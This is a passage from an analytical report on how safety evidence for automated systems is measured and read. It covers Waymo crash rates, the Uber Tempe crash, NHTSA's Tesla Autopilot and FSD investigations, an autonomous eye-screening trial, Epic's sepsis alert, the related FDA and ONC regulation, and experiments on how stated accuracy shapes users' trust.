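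A rider would find the risk of one trip more useful than a percentage. At Waymo's average rate, a five-mile ride has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of a crash that injures anyone, inside or outside the car, compared with about 1 in 53,000 at the human rate. The difference is a good reason to choose a Waymo over an average driver on a city street. But a careful, sober driver can't use it to decide whether to leave her own car at home, and it doesn't apply to freeway rides.

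A regulator can use the comparison with human drivers to judge whether driverless cars as a whole are reducing injuries. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for nearly perfect ones. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), RAND made the counterargument that a crash by an immature system could anger the public enough to stop the industry. But NHTSA also has to decide whether a particular version has a defect and whether the repair worked. A faulty release can make 3,000 cars ignore school buses in the same way, whereas a bad human driver affects only one car. The human average helps little with that decision. The regulator needs the incidents listed by software version, along with the number of similar encounters that went well.

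The Austin school district had to decide whether to press Waymo to stop operating during school hours. Waymo has told the public that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and that may well be true across its cities. But the district needed to know how often the version of Waymo's software then on its streets drove past a stopped school bus, and it had to work that out from its own cameras.

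## Supervised driving: when the driver is part of the safety argument

Waymo needs evidence that its cars can drive with nobody at the wheel. Carmakers can sell automated steering and speed control with much less evidence, because they rely on a driver to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over when the system makes an error. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies these systems as Level 2 on its six-level scale of driving automation. Developers use a similar argument when they test an unfinished driverless system on public roads with an employee in the driver's seat. In both cases, safety depends on the fraction of errors that the person catches, which tests of the software cannot measure.

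### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself along a fixed route with one employee, the operator, at the wheel. Arizona had no process for approving such tests on safety grounds, and NHTSA had no standard for the software, so Uber decided for itself how much evidence of safety was enough. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

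| Seconds before impact | What the software took the woman for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
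| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification. After most changes, it therefore treated the woman as a new, stationary object. When it kept a classification long enough to detect her movement, it predicted that she would continue along her lane, as it assumed vehicles and bicycles would. It never recognised her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

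The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because it worried about sudden stops for false alarms. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but no alert told her to do so. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision. When the delay ended, the braking that Uber permitted could not prevent this one, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

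The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Its standard system avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, repeated the situation on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

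### Where the operator was looking

Uber was relying on the operator to brake in such an emergency. A camera inside the car showed that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the woman, and looked up about 1 second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no such activity.

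The driver could respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at the start of the one-second delay would have left her only 1.2 seconds.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. A tablet then made recording simpler, so the company gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. That person had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if they looked away for other reasons.

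Uber already had evidence that some operators did not watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors seldom looked at videos of operators, usually only after someone had reported a problem, so Uber did not know how common phone use was. It had no record of checking this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a reward for her performance.

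The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. Uber later put the second person back in the car, removed the braking delay and kept the Volvo system switched on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

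### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Its users are ordinary customers, without the training or supervision that Uber's operators had. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and closed the investigation in April 2024.

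NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, mostly because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. Those 489 included 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering. Thirteen crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

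For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Most of these drivers had more time to react than the Uber operator would have had if she had been watching. But where the data showed the driver's response, 82 percent either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so they had passed the car's attention checks.

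The figures are good evidence that the checks were inadequate, but they don't show how often drivers fail, because NHTSA examined crashes and nobody counted the times a driver noticed an error and corrected it. The crash rate is also uncertain. Tesla's cars automatically report few crashes in which airbags or similar devices don't fire, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes police record. Tesla's published crash rates also usually count only crashes in which such a device fired.

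### How the car checks and warns the driver

A car can check for attention by measuring the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel, which shows that someone is holding the wheel but not where they are looking. The steering can also discourage drivers from staying involved. In NHTSA's tests, Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and Autosteer switched off when they did. Other makers' systems paused and then resumed automatically. In a Tesla, cruise control could stay on after Autosteer had switched off, so the car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane. The agency studied 55 crashes of this kind in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering.

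A camera that follows the driver's gaze comes closer to measuring attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed one that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. If a similar camera had alerted the operator in Tempe after three seconds, the alert would have come three seconds before impact. She had needed three seconds to take over on the earlier occasion, so the alert might have come too late to save the pedestrian. But she had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact, and a camera could have revealed the habit long before the crash.

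Designers often make alerts escalate, from a message on the screen to a sound and finally to the loss of the feature. Escalation gives an attentive driver a chance to correct a brief lapse, but each extra stage takes time. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. The warning must leave enough time for the driver to look up, understand the situation and act, which takes longer than putting a hand back on the wheel.

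A system's name also affects what drivers expect of it. NHTSA concluded that "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other makers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". The agency did not measure the effect of the name separately, so how much it contributed to the crashes is unknown. NHTSA gave more weight to Tesla's pairing of a system that does much of the driving with weak checks on the driver supervising it, and called the company "an industry outlier" for this.

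### The 2023 recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 vehicles in the United States with Autopilot, acknowledging in its recall report that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update intended to make warnings more effective and show more clearly which features were on. According to Tesla's description, quoted by Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, the update includes additional checks when a driver uses Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approaches traffic controls. A driver who repeatedly fails to show sustained attention eventually loses access to Autosteer.

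Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the vehicles, almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether their drivers now watch the road more.

On the day NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it opened another into whether the recall worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites worrying results from preliminary tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. This is a serious weakness if the drivers who most dislike the warnings are the ones who need them. But without the number of miles driven before and after the update, the 20 crashes cannot show whether the remedy reduced the risk.

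### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can follow a route, change lanes, turn and park, but Tesla requires the driver to supervise it throughout. Tesla sells it by subscription in the United States for $99 a month. Investigations of FSD have not reached findings like those on Autopilot.

| Subject of the NHTSA investigation | Vehicles | Latest reported step |
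|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's checks on drivers | 2.03 million | Closed in April 2024, after the recall |
| Whether that recall worked | 2.03 million | Opened in April 2024 |
| FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis opened in March 2026 |
| FSD and traffic violations | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation opened in October 2025 |
| Moving a parked car by phone | 2.6 million | Closed in April 2026 |

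In the visibility investigation, NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or similar conditions impair its cameras, and how it warns the driver. A driver can only compensate for an impaired camera if the warning comes early enough. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* cites a Reuters report that nine crashes, one of them fatal, led to the investigation's current stage.

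The other open FSD investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or entered lanes against traffic. A Xinhua article, carried by Sina as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Tesla had not responded at the time but updated the software that week. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), NHTSA knew of about 100 crashes involving the phone feature but closed that investigation after finding only low-speed incidents with minor damage and no injuries.

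Reports about single crashes are weaker evidence. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, according to *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026). One concerns a car, reportedly using driver assistance, that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another death for which Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three fatal crashes from an investigation still in progress. The system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to judge whether it did.

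A Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed the system was active.

Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi has written to the US transport secretary asking for action on Tesla drivers who fall asleep, after NBC News found dozens of videos that seemed to show them. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news article, summarises the letter. Krishnamoorthi alleged that some owners get around the driver monitoring by covering the cabin camera with a folded banknote or wearing sunglasses. He also objected to a message that tells drowsy drivers to stay focused while using FSD, because it could encourage them to switch the system on when tired.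 These are allegations, and videos that people choose to post cannot show how common the behaviour is.

Tesla says that Autopilot and FSD are not self-driving systems and that drivers must actively supervise them. This requirement is not evidence that drivers do so, and in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed, they often did not.

### Does better automation make drivers less attentive?

If a car needs a correction every 10 miles, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year has to intervene about 1,200 times. If the car improves to one correction every 10,000 miles, she intervenes about once a year, so she gets little practice and has little reason to expect an error on any particular trip. The rare error may also come in a difficult situation, such as when a fire engine is stopped on a fast road. As with the allergy app, lost attention can cancel part or all of the improvement.

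The NTSB cites studies in which people were worse at detecting failures when the automated system seldom failed. It also cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. The effect is weaker in simple tasks. The agency included inattention and overreliance in the probable cause of two earlier crashes of cars with Level 2 systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

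The crash investigations fit this explanation, but testing it would require comparing similar drivers using more and less reliable versions of the same system. The Tempe operator is an imperfect example, because she was deliberately watching a television show and the software had handed control back to her less than 20 minutes before the crash. NHTSA's comparison of carmakers suggests that attention depends on the design of the checks as well as on how well the car drives. A developer that relies on the driver would have to measure attention in the finished car, and again after every major update, including those that improve the software.

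## Two medical systems: autonomous eye screening and a sepsis alert

Medical staff often can't check a system's output as directly as a driver supervising Autopilot can by watching the road. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, diagnoses an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor looking at the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised it in 2018 after a trial that had set its criteria for success in advance. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each hospital patient a risk score, and doctors and nurses decide what to do about it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and outside researchers later found that its first version performed poorly.

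### A trial in ordinary clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR is software that lets a primary care clinic do the screening itself. A staff member takes two photographs of each retina, and within seconds the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease, or that the images are too poor to use. The clinic refers patients with detected disease to an eye specialist.

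In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, none of whom had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, but a separate company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

The researchers compared the software with a strict reference standard. Certified photographers took wide-angle, three-dimensional photographs of each participant's retinas, and three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. Neither the photographers nor the readers saw the software's results. The photographs covered more than twice the area that the software examined, so the readers could find disease that the software's images did not show.

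An almost identical version of the software had detected 97 percent of cases in an earlier laboratory study, where experts judged the same images as the software. In the clinics, the software detected about 87 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the wider reference photographs, the greater skill of the certified photographers and the less selective recruitment of patients. A buyer who knew only the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 in every 100 cases, instead of about 13.

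For 819 participants, the researchers had both a diagnosis from the software and a complete expert grading:

| Expert grading | Software: detected | Software: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No disease or mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, here 173 of 198. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 556 of 621. The published figures, 87.2 percent for sensitivity and 90.7 percent for specificity, come from a statistical model and differ slightly from these raw shares. The specificity figure includes a correction because, partway through the study, the researchers recruited extra participants with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough people with the disease.

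### What the trial had to rule out

A trial of this kind tests whether the results could plausibly come from a system that is not good enough. The researchers set that limit at 75 percent for sensitivity and 77.5 percent for specificity. To succeed, the trial had to reject both of these hypotheses:

sensitivity < 75%, and specificity < 77.5%.

In practice, the lower end of each 95 percent interval had to be above the limit. The measured sensitivity, 87.2 percent, would mean little without its interval. If the software had detected 7 of 8 people with the disease, its sensitivity would have been similar, at 87.5 percent, but could easily have been due to luck.

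| | Result | 95 percent interval | Limit to rule out | Planning value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the system exceeded the planning values in the last column. These were the alternative hypotheses the researchers used to calculate how many participants they needed, and they also reflected the regulator's requirements. The whole interval for specificity is above the planning value, but the interval for sensitivity extends below its planning value of 85 percent, although the measured result is higher. If the true sensitivity were exactly 85 percent, a trial of this size would still produce a result at least this good about one time in five. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the sensitivity is above 75 percent but weak evidence that it is above 85. Among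 1,000 people with the disease, the software would miss about 130 at the measured sensitivity and about 180 at the lower end of the interval.

Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases, judged by the same grading standard. The comparison is rough because those studies had different patients. But many of the people screened would otherwise not be examined at all.

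The missed cases were also mostly the less urgent ones. The software detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. When the researchers added a scan that measures retinal swelling, the group grew to 51, and the software had detected 47 of them.

### Untrained operators and unusable photographs

The trial also tested the people who would use the system. The operators were existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye. They received four hours of training before the study and none afterwards. If the software rejected their photographs, they could try up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and try up to three times more. About 65 percent of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24 percent needed the drops. The interface helped make the system safer because operators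 learned within seconds that an image was too poor and could retake it while the patient was still there.

The software never accepted the photographs of 33 people, or 4 percent of those with an expert grading. Ten of the 33 had the disease. The published sensitivity excludes these ten, and it would fall to 83 percent if they were counted as missed. That lower figure would understate sensitivity at a clinic that sends every patient with rejected photographs to a specialist, but it would be fair for a clinic that files the result and does nothing.

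Another 40 participants had no complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case by assuming that the software had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent and specificity to 89.8 percent. The lower ends of the intervals, 76.7 and 85.9 percent, were still above the limits, so the missing gradings could not have changed the trial's outcome.

Almost half of the people without a full result had clouded lenses or lenses that could not be graded, compared with a tenth of the others. The main figures therefore apply less well to a clinic with many older patients and untreated cataracts.

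### What a negative result means to the patient

Nobody at the clinic normally checks the diagnosis, so the software has to be accurate enough on its own. The contract reflects this by making the manufacturer liable instead of the clinician, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, which calls the arrangement exceptional.

In the trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result, about 4 percent, had more than mild disease. A later screening could catch such cases, because people found to have no disease or mild disease should be screened again after a year, but this helps only those who come back.

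The negative result also covers only one disease. The expert readers noticed a possible sign of glaucoma, an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, in 11 participants, and the software gave 6 of them a negative result. It also gave negative results to 13 of 26 people with changes that can be early signs of macular degeneration. The researchers had not designed the trial to measure this, and the numbers are small. But a patient who hears that the computer found nothing could reasonably conclude that her eyes are healthy and skip her next full examination. The clinic should tell patients which disease the software checks for and that they could still have others.

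Results elsewhere may also differ. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of AI models for the disease, cites a Dutch study in which the system's sensitivity was between 79 and 91 percent, depending on the grading standard.

### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a score between 0 and 100 from data in the patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

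The sepsis alert's errors have different consequences from those of IDx-DR. Doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert, so a patient the alert misses may still be treated. A false alert takes up staff time and may make staff more likely to ignore the next one.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study in two Houston emergency departments, cites earlier research on the model's first version in admitted patients. In that research, the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases at standard thresholds, and only 12 percent of its alerts were true. For every 100 patients with sepsis, staff would have received 33 true alerts and about 240 false ones, and no alert for the other 67 patients.

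Part of the problem may have been that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that Epic developed the model against outcomes that did not follow the clinical definition of sepsis, and that the model did not transfer well between hospitals. In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed these concerns and that each hospital can adjust with its own past data.

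Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems. The new model sent the alerts while the old one ran in the background, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. The new model was better at every site and on every measure. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new model, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

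### From prevalence to true alerts

The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of patients who develop the condition. If p is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, then

share of true alerts = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t)).

In the University of Michigan study, 4.1 percent of patients had sepsis, or 41 in 1,000. The model's sensitivity was 60 percent, so it detects about 25 of those 41. Its specificity was 83 percent, so it also flags 17 percent of the other 959 patients, or about 163. Staff therefore respond to 188 patients to find 25 with sepsis, and about 13 percent of the alerts are true. Most alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 23 to 1.

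To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold at each one that detected 60 percent of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| True alerts | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

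Developers usually summarise such a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), shown in the first row. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The AUROC does not depend on prevalence or on any particular threshold. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's prevalence, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been true. The thresholds also varied widely, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could detect far fewer or far more than 60 percent of its own cases.

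### What one accuracy figure hides

Epic told Wong and colleagues that its own tests of the second version at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. The independent results, from 0.82 to 0.92, are consistent with that. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have had a fair estimate of the AUROC, but would not have known that at most a quarter of the patients who set off an alert would develop sepsis.

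Another hidden choice is what counts as a correct alert. The figures above are per patient, so an alert on Monday counts as correct if sepsis begins on Thursday, but a nurse needs to know whether the patient is about to become seriously ill. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical Michigan patient had 93 of them. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores and looked only four hours ahead, sepsis followed between 2 and 4 percent of the scores above the threshold. At Michigan, staff would have to evaluate 69 high scores to find one such case.

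*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar contrast in another group of patients. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospital stay but only 0.62 per score, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. These counts probably overstate how many alerts staff would see, because a patient who stays at high risk has many high scores in a row. Hospitals can suppress repeated alerts, for example for eight hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

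The sensitivity of 60 percent was also calculated without some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave an early alert for about 42 percent of sepsis patients there. No prediction could have come much earlier for the excluded patients, but a hospital that planned its staffing around 60 percent would expect too many early alerts.

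The second version often produced a high score before staff acted. For the patients it detected, the typical lead over the first antibiotic, blood culture or similar order was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, depending on the site, which is long enough to matter in sepsis. But the study measured predictions, so it can't show whether patients were treated sooner or whether fewer died. Those outcomes would also depend on how staff respond to high scores, most of which are false alarms.

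### Which software the FDA reviews

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Its makers then do not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after the software goes on sale. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a summary by CITI Program, a training provider, describe:

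- It does not process medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not drive it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

IDx-DR fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs, and nobody at the clinic reviews its reasoning either. A sepsis score is harder to classify. It can be calculated from the patient's record without any images, but the number alone gives a doctor little to review.

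The fourth criterion resembles EASA's proposed exemption for tools whose outputs someone fully and independently verifies. But the American law, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), refers to what the software is "intended for", so the criterion seems to require a design that makes the review possible, not evidence that busy clinicians carry it out. If they don't, the software may be used without an FDA review or a careful check by a clinician.

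The FDA issued guidance in 2022 explaining how it interpreted the four criteria. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that this guidance imposed conditions without a clear basis in the law and held back useful products. The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now reach the market without prior review, but Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the overall framework remains intact.

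Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the document does not mention AI. A day later, the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

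### Model cards and the rule that required them

A hospital that buys unreviewed software needs another source of information about it. One such source is a model card, a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, data and performance. In 2024, a federal rule known as HTI-1 made similar disclosure compulsory for certified patient-record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, required developers to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the requirement's purpose as helping users judge for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe.

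*ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online guide, counts 31 attributes, including the tool's output, its intended use, uses it is unsuitable for, and descriptions of the training and test data. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had until the end of 2024 to provide them in plain language, directly on the screen or through a link.

ONC had used sepsis as one of its main examples of the requirement's benefits. It estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. In December 2025, it proposed to abolish the requirement. ONC wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It had also found no published research showing that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluated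 or used AI. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC also cited a presidential order to remove barriers to AI development.

This is a striking admission, but weak evidence that the labels were useless. The attributes had been available for less than a year, and the lack of public evidence may only mean that nobody had published a count. The reports about clinicians came from the companies that had to pay for the labels. Clinicians treating patients may also be the wrong people to ask, because a committee choosing a sepsis model for a hospital has good reason to read about training data, while a doctor responding to an alert at night has none. ONC could have had developers record who opened the pages and how often.

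TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule keeps many of the other provisions ONC had proposed to delete, but it removes this one. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes all source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, and takes effect on 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that ONC may address AI oversight again in a later rule.

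National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check whether they still have duties under their customer contracts, applicable FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. Hospitals can still ask for the same information when negotiating contracts, but they will have to know what to ask for.

The sepsis results suggest that a buyer needs to know the sensitivity and the share of alerts that are true at a stated threshold, the prevalence in the test population, and the period within which a prediction counts as correct. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of sepsis prediction models, also recommends reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds that hospitals would use. A hospital could then use the formula above to estimate its own alerts per 1,000 patients, which its nurses would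 find easier to judge than an AUROC.

Even a good label is based on other hospitals' patients, so Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution validate the model locally. They also note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without doing so. The four organisations in their study had researchers who could run this validation, but a small rural hospital may have nobody with the time or training, and would probably have to rely on the developer's figures.

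## Experiments on how users read accuracy, confidence and warnings

There was little evidence on whether clinicians used the abolished software labels, but researchers have run controlled experiments on other information about AI systems, such as a system's accuracy or its confidence in a single answer. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) calls such information a "soft" assurance because it is meant to influence a user's trust, and uses "hard" assurance for the structured evidence that supports certification.

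In a typical experiment, participants answer a question, see the system's answer and may then change their own. Researchers count how often people adopt the system's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. The share of wrong answers that people reject is the fraction c in the formula for residual errors. A good display makes people adopt more of the right answers without adopting more of the wrong ones.

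### Stated accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 crowd workers (people paid to do short online tasks) to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Each worker made 40 predictions with a model's help. Some read at the start that the model was right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of earlier cases, and others received no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions, so any systematic difference in how they used them came from the figure.

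People who were told the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate adopted its answer more often than the other participants. Those who were told 60 or 70 percent behaved much like those who were given no figure. Halfway through the experiment, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80 percent of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and about 1.4 percent afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no measurable difference.

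Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied the performance that participants saw:

| Model's score on the first 20 cases | Stated figures compared | Effect of the stated figure after the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% and 90% | Not significant |
| 55% | 50% and 90% | Substantial |
| 80% | None, 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% | Significant but smaller than before |
| 100% | 60% and 90% | Significant |

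People who saw the model score 80 percent reasonably kept the stated figure in mind, because 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would get 16 or fewer out of 20 about one time in eight. It would get 11 or fewer less than once in 10,000 times, so a score of 55 percent is strong evidence that the 90 percent figure does not apply to these cases. Participants in the third experiment still gave that figure weight. A user whose hospital or roads differ from those in the developer's test data could make the same mistake.

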